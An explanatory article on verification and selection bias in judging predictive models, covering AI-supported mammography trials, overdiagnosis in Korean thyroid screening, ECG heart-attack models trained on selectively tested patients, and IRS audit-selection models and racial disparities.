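In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more imaging. If the new images also look suspicious, she has a biopsy. The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women through this process (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists recalled about 42, about 10 had a biopsy and about 6 had cancer. The roughly 958 who were not recalled got a normal result that nobody confirmed. A biopsy would hardly have been possible for them, because a doctor who sees no abnormality does not know where to put the needle (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy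 studies*, 2011).

An auditor who counts every woman who was not recalled as healthy will overrate the AI. In the PRAIM study, the software tagged mammograms as "normal" if it rated them very low-risk. In the group where radiologists used the software, 154,891 mammograms had this tag. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women with this tag, and 20 of them had cancer. The whole group had 1,679 confirmed cancers, so the software seems to have missed only 1.2% of them. But nearly 99% of the women with a "normal" tag had no further examination, so this figure leaves out every cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed.

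This is verification bias, which Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978 as "work-up bias".

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published their correction in 1983. It assumes that unchecked women have cancer as often as checked women with the same test result and the same recorded characteristics. Let $N_{tx}$ be the number of women with test result $t$ (1 if flagged, 0 if not) and recorded characteristic $x$, and let $\hat p_{tx}$ be the share of checked women in that group who turned out to have cancer. Then

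$$\widehat{\text{sensitivity}} = \frac{\sum_x N_{1x}\,\hat p_{1x}}{\sum_x N_{1x}\,\hat p_{1x} + \sum_x N_{0x}\,\hat p_{0x}}.$$

In this invented example the recorded characteristic is a family history of breast cancer, and doctors fully examined some women in every group:

| | Women | Checked | Cancers found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, family history | 100 | 80 | 16 | 20 |
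| Flagged, no family history | 400 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| Unflagged, family history | 500 | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Unflagged, no family history | 9,000 | 450 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 830 | 41 | 100 |

In the fourth group, 1 of the 450 women checked had cancer, which gives an estimate of 20 cancers among all 9,000. The estimated sensitivity is 60 out of 100 cancers, or 60%. Counting only the 41 confirmed cancers would give 36 out of 41, or 88%. The 60% estimate again uses inverse probability weighting, with the share of women checked in each group as the probability.

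Ignoring family history would give an estimate of 43%. Doctors checked a fifth of the unflagged women with a family history but only a twentieth of the others, so most of the cancers they found among unflagged women came from a small high-risk group. Applying the cancer rate among all the checked women to all 9,500 unflagged women would greatly overestimate the number of missed cancers.

Even with the right characteristics, the estimate can depend on very few people. If doctors had found no cancer in the fourth group, the estimated sensitivity would be 75%, and if they had found two, it would be 50%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients in which a single biopsy result moves the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in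 which a tenth got the definitive check. On average, the corrected AUROC was about equal to the true value of 0.75, but in individual runs it typically fell between 0.58 and 0.86.

A larger study would reduce this kind of error, but not the error that arises when doctors act on signs they do not record. Suppose a doctor feels a lump and orders a full examination but does not record the lump. The one cancer found in the fourth group might then be the only one among all 9,000 women. The true total would be 81 cancers and the true sensitivity 74%, so the correction would have made the system look worse than it is. De Groot and colleagues note that this cannot be checked from the data, because testing the assumption requires the missing information.

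In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure in breast cancer diagnosis*, El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022) studied a needle test for breast tumours at a French cancer centre. Pathologists examined tissue from 139 tumours that had tested negative and found cancer in 24, or 17%. The researchers used the Begg and Greenes method to apply the same rate to the other 632 negative tumours. This added an estimated 109 missed cancers and lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

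But doctors had followed 472 of those 632 tumours with imaging for 18 months, and only one had proved malignant. A rate of 17% would have meant about 80. Follow-up is less reliable than biopsy, but is unlikely to have missed that many. Doctors had probably sent the most worrying cases for biopsy. A second correction, which also used age, tumour size and an imaging score, gave 87%, so these records apparently did not include what had worried the doctors. The uncorrected 97% may well be closer to the truth.

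### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. For example, a woman may notice a lump and go to her doctor. Neither her visit nor the cancer registry's record of the diagnosis depends on the AI's score, so registries provide outcomes for women who never had a biopsy at screening.

However, an interval cancer is not necessarily one that screening should have caught. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They still saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases, and in the other 37 they saw something the first readers had potentially missed. Registries can also undercount errors, because a slow-growing cancer that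 the readers missed may cause no symptoms before the next screening.

Biopsy and follow-up also define disease differently. In De Groot and colleagues' example of appendicitis, a pathologist may find a few inflamed cells in an appendix, while follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without surgery. Treating two such checks as interchangeable causes an error they call differential verification bias, and they recommend reporting a test's accuracy separately for each check. Breast screening studies usually combine the two, calculating sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers.

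### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading after their mammograms (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the scores, and on mammograms scoring 8 or more they could also display marks around suspicious areas.

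Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the results of two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
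| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

About 98% of the women were never recalled, so nobody knows how many in either group had cancer. But the women were assigned to groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, $C$. The shares found at screening were then $338/C$ and $262/C$, and their ratio is 1.29 whatever $C$ is. With 400 cancers in each group, the shares would be about 85% and 66%; with 600, they would be 56% and 44%. Randomization can therefore show how much better one procedure is at finding cancer, but not what share of cancers either one finds.

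The trial compared two ways of working, each involving radiologists. The software marked about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall the women with these mammograms unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them. A hospital whose radiologists trusted the software more, or less, might get different results.

The evidence is weaker for interval cancers than for detection. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported reading passed the planned test, which was whether its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases",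 which matches the counts, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. AI-supported reading also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), which is encouraging, though these numbers are small too.

### A German study in which radiologists chose

PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI, but its radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI-supported viewer. The researchers counted a mammogram in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer. During the study, they learned that some radiologists looked at the "normal" tags in their worklist first, read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. As a result, the AI group contained easier cases, with 59.4% of its mammograms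 tagged "normal" compared with 53.3% in the control group.

Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. For each pair of radiologists, they estimated how likely the pair was to use AI on mammograms with a "normal" tag and on those without one. They then weighted each mammogram by its probability of being in the other group. This method, called overlap weighting, relies most on mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. It also avoids the very large weights that inverse probability weighting would give to the few AI readings by radiologists who rarely used it.

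The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | about 8% more |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more |
| Women recalled, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | about 16% more |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

After weighting, AI support found considerably more cancers with no additional recalls, whereas in the raw figures it appeared to find only a few more cancers, with many more recalls. The weighted result is more believable because the radiologists' habits clearly distorted the raw figures. But it depends on the assumption that, for the same pair of radiologists and the same tag, the choice of viewer was unrelated to whether the woman had cancer.

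That assumption could fail because mammograms without a "normal" tag range from slightly unusual to obviously cancerous. If radiologists switched to their old software when they saw something worrying, the control group would still have had more than its share of cancers, and the weighted result would understate the benefit of AI. Other habits could lead it to overstate the benefit. The researchers found almost the same result when they also accounted for age, breast density and screening round. When they applied their method to a made-up intervention that could not have had any effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points remains possible.

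PRAIM also doesn't show how often radiologists were right to overrule the software. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed a warning. This happened 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and the study had no data on interval cancers with which to check those decisions. The researchers planned to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

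### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else before they caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to surgery and anxiety for no benefit. Neither biopsies nor registries can identify these cases. A pathologist will confirm that the tumor is cancer, and once doctors treat it, nobody can observe whether it would have stayed harmless. If screening misses a harmless cancer, it never appears in the registry as an interval cancer.

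Overdiagnosis therefore makes a screening method look more sensitive. Suppose the 76 additional cancers in MASAI's AI-supported group had all been harmless, and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338 out of 431), which is most of the rise to 80.5% that Gommers and colleagues reported.

South Korea shows how large the problem of overdiagnosis can become. Its national cancer screening programme, which began in 1999, did not cover the thyroid, but cheap thyroid ultrasound scans became common around the same time. By 2011 the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses was 15 times that of 1993, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) drew wide attention to the increase. Diagnoses peaked at 115.0 per 100,000 people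 in 2012 and fell to 63.5 by 2015 as concern about overdiagnosis spread. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found no matching rise and fall in deaths.

The pattern of diagnoses makes it unlikely that dangerous cancers became more common while better treatment kept deaths level. *A decade of thyroidology* reports that regions with more thyroid screening had more diagnoses. Richer Koreans had more scans and more thyroid cancer diagnoses than poorer ones, but less lung cancer and fewer strokes, which thyroid scans do not detect.

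When diagnoses fell, another statistic became misleading. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.76 deaths from the disease per 1,000 patient-years among people diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. When doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, this rate rises because the remaining patients are sicker on average. Diagnoses fell by 45% between 2012 and 2015, which alone would raise the rate from 0.76 to about 1.4 if the number of deaths stayed the same. The study also followed recent patients for a shorter time, and the most aggressive cancers kill early, which could explain some of the remaining increase. Kim and colleagues suggest that doctors may have begun to overlook dangerous cancers, but earlier studies they cite found that thyroid cancer deaths in the population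 as a whole kept falling.

### What the type of tumour can tell

Supporters of AI-supported screening reply that the additional breast cancers do not look harmless. In MASAI, Hernström and colleagues classified 53 of the 76 as invasive (grown into surrounding tissue) and 23 as in situ (not yet invasive). Each group had only three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, which are especially likely to be harmless. AI-supported reading found 12 more high-grade cancers of this type, and 16 triple-negative cancers (an aggressive subtype) compared with 6 in the other group. An expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the trial's additional cancers suggested a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

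Small size and clear lymph nodes are weak evidence that a cancer was harmful, because a harmless cancer would have them too. The additional thyroid cancers in South Korea were also mostly small. A tumour's grade and subtype are better guides to how it is likely to behave, and these results are mixed. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers in MASAI, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. In PRAIM, AI support found about one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and more than half of this increase was in situ cancers. Invasive cancers increased by 7.8%, but the margin of error included zero. The tumour types make it unlikely that all the additional cancers were harmless, but we can't tell from them how many were.

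Comparing the total number of cancers diagnosed in each group could eventually give a better answer. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening than standard reading, but the AI-supported group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the standard group. Since the groups were alike at the start, the standard group probably has undiagnosed counterparts to most of the 65 additional cancers. If these appear over the following years, AI-supported reading found cancers earlier, but if many never appear, it found cancers that did not need to be found.

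Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that studies of later screening rounds would help clarify the long-term benefits and risks (*Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*). Such studies will be most informative about overdiagnosis if the standard group continues to be screened without AI. Otherwise the software will start to find harmless cancers in that group too, and the two groups' totals will converge even if the AI group's additional cancers were harmless. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening.

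## Heart attack prediction from patients whom doctors chose to test

In breast screening, a lump that a doctor felt but did not record could distort the estimate of how many cancers a system missed. Unrecorded signs can cause a more serious problem when developers train a model on the patients whom doctors chose to test, because the model may rank patients in the wrong order. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies this problem in models that read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity.

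The models predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors check for a blocked artery by catheterisation, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries and take X-ray images. Because the procedure is invasive, they reserve it for patients who worry them. Reasons for worry include an abnormal ECG, severe pain and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A model given only the ECG has no information about the pain or the troponin level.

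### How a normal trace comes to look dangerous

Some forms of the disease show up on the ECG, but others can leave it normal. Doctors may catheterise a patient because of an abnormal ECG alone. If they catheterise a patient with a normal ECG, something else probably worried them, and that is often a real sign of disease. Disease can therefore be very common among tested patients with normal ECGs, even if it is much rarer among all patients with normal ECGs.

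Schubert and colleagues built a simulation of this. The table applies its settings to 1,000 patients with the most normal trace and 1,000 with the most abnormal one. Hidden disease, which the trace does not reveal, is equally common in both groups. A warning sign such as pain occurs in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of patients who have the sign. They test 5% of patients without the sign if the trace is normal and 90% if it is abnormal.

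| | Most normal trace | Most abnormal trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden disease | 318 | 318 |
| Visible disease | 34 | 239 |
| All patients with disease | 352 of 1,000 (35%) | 557 of 1,000 (56%) |
| Tested patients with disease | 264 of 351 (75%) | 501 of 900 (56%) |
| Untested patients with disease | 88 of 649 (14%) | 56 of 100 (56%) |

A model that learned perfectly from the tested patients would predict a 75% risk for patients with a normal trace and a 56% risk for those with an abnormal one. Among untested patients, the true risks are 14% and 56%.

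Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let $U$ stand for hidden disease, and let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the chances of a test for patients with trace $x$ who do and do not have it. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(U \mid x, \text{tested})}{\Pr(\text{not } U \mid x, \text{tested})} = \frac{\Pr(U)}{\Pr(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}.$$

For the normal trace, $a$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.815, and $b$ is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.135. Being tested therefore multiplies the odds of hidden disease by $a/b$, or six, which raises its probability from 32% to 74%. Among untested patients the factor is $(1-a)/(1-b)$, or 0.21, and the probability falls to 9%. For the abnormal trace, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, so the probability stays at 32%. Among tested patients, hidden disease is 42 percentage points more common in those with normal traces than in those with abnormal traces, while visible disease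 is only 23 points less common, so the ranking reverses.

Doctors in this simulation test about 63% of patients, far more than in a real emergency department. But the reversal depends on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. If doctors tested a tenth as many patients of each kind, the tested patients would still have risks of 75% and 56%, and the model would learn the same wrong order.

Schubert and colleagues also varied how targeted the testing was and how much disease was hidden. With 70% of disease hidden, as in the table, the model's AUROC among untested patients dropped below 0.5 once testing was about 60% of the way from random to fully targeted. With fully targeted testing, it dropped below 0.5 once 35% to 40% of disease was hidden. Neither targeted testing nor hidden disease alone pushed it below 0.5.

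### Results from Boston and Chongqing

The real data came from two datasets. One, from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, links emergency patients' ECGs to their later outcomes. It includes 2,437 visits followed by catheterisation within ten days and 65,854 with neither catheterisation nor a stress test in that time. The other has 19,955 ECGs from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China. All of these patients had their coronary arteries imaged, so the dataset has detailed diagnoses but no untested patients.

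In the first experiment, the researchers took three large ECG models and trained them further on Boston's catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. In the second, they trained separate models for different diagnoses on data from Chongqing and applied them to the Boston patients. The diagnoses included two kinds of heart attack that usually show clearly on an ECG: a complete or nearly complete blockage of an artery, and STEMI, which doctors define by a characteristic change in the trace. They also included NSTEMI, a heart attack without that change, and unstable angina, in which the heart gets too little blood but troponin levels don't indicate damage. The table gives AUROCs for the Boston patients.

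| Model trained to predict | Stent or bypass, tested patients | Cardiac event within 30 days, tested patients | Cardiac event within 30 days, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stent or bypass (three models, Boston) | 0.740–0.770 | – | 0.381–0.478 |
| Blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
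| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The three Boston models did well on tested patients and worse than guessing on untested ones. The two scores are based on different outcomes, because untested patients have no catheterisation results. For those patients, Schubert and colleagues scored the models on major cardiac events over the next 30 days. Many patients with a missed blockage have no such event, and some patients have one for another reason. The fall in AUROC therefore reflects both the change of patients and the change of outcome.

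For the Chongqing models, the middle column separates the effect of changing the outcome from the effect of changing the patients. The score for the model of any acute coronary syndrome fell from 0.687 to 0.573 when only the outcome changed, and to 0.517 when the patients changed as well, so about two-thirds of the decline came from the outcome. For unstable angina, each change accounted for roughly half of the decline. Even this comparison is imperfect, because catheterised patients often receive treatment that can prevent a later event.

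The unstable angina result has another possible explanation. In the Chongqing training data, the counts for STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina add up to the total for acute coronary syndrome, so no trace carried two of these labels. Every heart attack was therefore a negative example for the unstable angina model, and heart attacks made up 23% of its negatives. The model would learn to give low scores to heart attacks visible in the trace even if doctors had tested everyone. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the lowest-scoring tenth had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the highest-scoring tenth.

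The model for any acute coronary syndrome is better evidence for selection, since heart attacks were positive examples in its training. Its risk curve was U-shaped, with more events at both the lowest and highest scores. A model that had learned both real signs of heart attacks and the misleading association with normal traces would be expected to produce such a curve. Unstable angina made up 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in its training, the same share that the simulation assigns to hidden disease, although some patients with unstable angina probably had abnormal traces. Other heart disease could also have contributed. If doctors catheterise patients with heart failure and find no artery to open, a model may learn that their abnormal traces mean low risk, although such patients often die.

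Whatever the cause, scores on tested patients would have been a poor guide to choosing a model. Of the five Chongqing models, the one for any acute coronary syndrome predicted stents and bypasses best but was nearly useless for untested patients. The blocked-artery model looked worse on tested patients but had the highest score on untested ones. Among untested patients, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the tenth that this model scored lowest to 30.5% in the tenth it scored highest. How visible a condition is on the ECG does not fully explain the models' results, since NSTEMI can leave the ECG normal and the model trained on it still reached 0.680.

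### Which accuracy measures go wrong

An auditor who knows roughly how doctors chose patients can sometimes tell which figures to distrust. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that estimated everyone's risk correctly. They hid some outcomes in different ways and recalculated the model's accuracy from the rest. Their measures included calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the disease.

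| Outcomes known for | Sensitivity | Precision | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | correct |
| Mostly hard-to-predict patients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | correct |
| Mostly easy-to-predict patients | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | correct |
| Mostly healthy patients | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | risks seem too high |
| Mostly ill patients | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | risks seem too low |

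If selection depends only on the outcome, AUROC doesn't change, because it is the probability that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. Losing half of the ill patients at random leaves the scores of the rest just as high on average, but it changes precision because it changes the ratio of ill to healthy patients.

In the heart simulation, unlike in these scenarios, selection depends on both the model's inputs and the outcome, because doctors respond to the trace and to pain that signals hidden disease. Calibration and AUROC then both fail, with a predicted risk of 75% where the true risk is 14%. The last two rows therefore do not show that AUROC is reliable whenever selection depends on the outcome.

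Inverse probability weighting recovered the correct value of every measure in all of these scenarios. But Corbin and colleagues had set the probabilities themselves, including those that depended on whether a patient was ill. An auditor would need outside evidence, such as the random survey in England, to estimate these.

They also simulated a case in which the developer controls part of the selection. Using Stanford hospital records, they trained three models to predict the results of common blood tests. When a result seemed nearly certain, an alert would advise the doctor to cancel the order. Canceled tests had no results, so the easiest cases were missing from the data. The AUROC calculated from the remaining tests was up to 20% too low, an error that could lead a hospital to abandon a model that worked. They recovered the correct AUROC by withholding a random share of the alerts and weighting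 the results of those tests accordingly.

If a doctor overrides an alert and runs the test anyway, the method discards the result, because the doctor may have had an unrecorded reason. The correction is reliable for tests that doctors had already ordered, but it provides no information about the patients an emergency department most needs to know about, those for whom nobody considered a test.

### What a repair needs to know

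In their heart simulation, Schubert and colleagues weighted patients using their estimated chance of being tested. When they estimated that chance from the trace alone, AUROC among untested patients stayed at 0.378, the same as without weights. Patients with the same trace all get the same weight, so the disease rate among tested patients with the most normal trace stays at 75%.

AUROC rose to 0.638 when the weights used the true probabilities of being tested, which also depend on the warning sign. This correction requires a record of the sign, and it can depend on very few patients. In the table's example, only one or two of the 259 tested patients with a normal trace and hidden disease lacked the sign. Each had a 5% chance of being tested and so represents 19 untested patients, and they account for about half of the estimated hidden disease in the untested group.

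Training only on visible disease also gave 0.638. The two scores match because the simulated trace is a single number, so any model whose risk rises with it ranks patients identically. Training only on visible disease requires diagnoses that separate it from hidden disease, and the resulting risk estimates are too low because they omit the hidden cases. A model would need the symptoms or blood results as inputs to find those cases. Schubert and colleagues suggest that models trained on biopsy-confirmed breast cancers could have the same problem, since some invasive lobular cancers do not show on a mammogram and doctors find them by other means.

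Outside information can partly make up for unrecorded signs. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) allows for unrecorded signs that influence both testing and disease. It also assumes that the disease's overall prevalence is known and that certain recorded characteristics affect testing only through the patient's risk. For example, a patient's height should not influence whether she gets a cancer test except through her risk of cancer.

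They applied the method to 54,746 younger British women, 51% of whom had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of the tested women were diagnosed with breast cancer, and the researchers set overall prevalence at 2%. Those figures alone imply a rate of about 1% among untested women, but they do not show which untested women are at risk, so the method also depends on the assumption about testing and on the model's mathematical form.

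Even this assumption may not hold in other settings. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. Doctors may base those decisions on what they notice at the bedside and on the same judgements the model is supposed to support, which makes any correction hard to justify.

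### Untested patients recorded as healthy

To avoid training only on tested patients, many developers record everyone else as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examine what happens if doctors also test some groups less than others, a combination they call disparate censorship. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 who are ill, and doctors test 80 of the ill patients in one group and 50 in the other. The recorded illness rates will be 8% and 5%. A model trained on these records may recommend fewer tests for the second group, which would make its future records understate illness again.

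Unequal testing does not always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately. If two groups have the same mix of recorded characteristics and the same risks, the model cannot distinguish them, so undertesting one lowers the estimated risk for both. In a simulation where one group had a higher risk, undertesting that group produced a gap in AUROC between the groups. Undertesting the lower-risk group never produced a gap above 0.01, even when the records missed nearly all of that group's true cases, so an auditor who compared only AUROCs would have found almost nothing wrong.

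Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how much testing differs in practice, using emergency visits to hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers compared patients of the same age and sex with the same complaint and urgency score:

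| White rate minus Black rate, matched patients | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Doctors ordered troponin, the test most relevant to heart attacks, more often for Black patients. The study does not show whether doctors tested one group too little or the other too much, and the matched patients may still have differed in how ill they were. The direct effect on a model is probably modest. Boston doctors ordered blood cultures for 10.3% of white and 9.5% of Black patients, a relative difference of about 8%. If that difference reflects undertesting, recorded infections in Black patients would be at most about 8% too low relative to those in white patients, provided the missing tests would have found infections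 no more often than the tests doctors ordered. The shortfall could grow if doctors followed the model's advice.

In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) propose a way to train on such records without treating every untested patient as healthy. Their method trains a model on tested patients and uses it to give each untested patient a provisional probability of disease. It then retrains on everyone, lowering the estimates most for untested patients who resemble those whom doctors usually test. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This offsets the advantage a frequently tested group has in the records.

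The method assumes that tests are accurate, that the recorded data include every direct cause of the disease, and that group membership affects testing but not disease once those data are known. In one set of simulations that met these assumptions, the method's median AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 when untested patients were counted as healthy. Training only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.815, but the method left a smaller difference in accuracy between the groups.

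Chang and Wiens also tried their method on 5,301 hospital patients, predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% had received a blood culture, so they treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them using invented rules for which patients get tested. The method's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. But the invented rules used only recorded data, so the experiment did not test how the method performs when doctors respond to unrecorded signs, such as the pain in the heart example.

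## US tax audits and the random sample that checks them

A tax authority can audit random taxpayers to find out what a model missed, whereas hospitals cannot catheterise random patients. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run random audits since tax year 2001 through its National Research Program, which measures how much tax people fail to report. It also uses AI models to help choose some of its other audits, and the random audits can show what those models miss. But the IRS has made the random sample much smaller, and since tax year 2019 it has used AI models to help choose that sample too.

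### Two kinds of audit

Nearly all IRS audits are operational audits, which aim to recover unpaid tax. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, report that only about 2% of the returns audited for tax year 2014 belonged to the research programme. Most audits are done by mail and cover a few issues, while examiners in a research audit check the return almost line by line.

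Since 1969 the IRS has used a statistical model called the Discriminant Function to rank returns by how likely an audit is to substantially change the tax owed. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) that the IRS fits this model only to research audits. Its training data therefore come from taxpayers who were not selected by an earlier score, which avoids the kind of selection that misled the heart attack models.

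### What the no-change rate leaves out

The IRS judges its choice of audits largely by the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that end without any change to the tax owed, or one minus precision. A low rate is desirable because an audit that finds nothing wastes staff time and burdens a taxpayer who may have done nothing wrong. But the rate covers only the people who were audited.

Suppose two tax offices each audit 1,000 of 100,000 returns and find nothing in 300 of them. Both have a no-change rate of 30%. If 2,000 of the first office's unaudited taxpayers evaded tax and 20,000 of the second's did, the first office caught 26% of its evaders and the second caught 3%.

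The no-change rate can also be misleading about the returns that are audited. According to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), large partnerships often have a high no-change rate partly because they consist of many connected partnerships with thousands of partners. Examiners struggle to trace the money through them, so an audit can end with no change even if the return contains errors.

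A selection method with a lower no-change rate can also bring in less revenue. When the IRS tested a new AI model for selecting individual returns, the results suggested that it would bring in more money per hour of audit work but also lead to more audits that end with no change. Suppose 100 audits of ten hours each produce 70 corrections averaging $4,000 under the old method, and 55 averaging $8,000 under the new one. Revenue rises from $280 to $440 an hour, while the no-change rate rises from 30% to 45%. TIGTA reports that the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

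### A racial disparity in audits

Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to study whom the IRS selects. They estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. These figures imply that the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers and 0.4% of the rest. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from name and neighbourhood. They reported a range because these estimates contain errors, and they checked the assumptions behind it on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records.

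Operational audits can reveal this gap, but they cannot show whether greater underreporting by Black taxpayers explains it, because they measure underreporting only among people the IRS chose to audit. Elzayn and colleagues therefore used nearly 72,000 random audits. They focused on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, because the disparity among these claimants was almost as large as in the whole population. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

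The random audits also let the researchers simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The IRS has said that its main programme for these claimants aims to find wrongly claimed credits. A simulated rule with that aim selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others. A rule aimed at finding the largest total of underreported tax selected them at a lower rate. The claimants who underreported most tended to have business income and were disproportionately non-Black, while returns from Black claimants seemed more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

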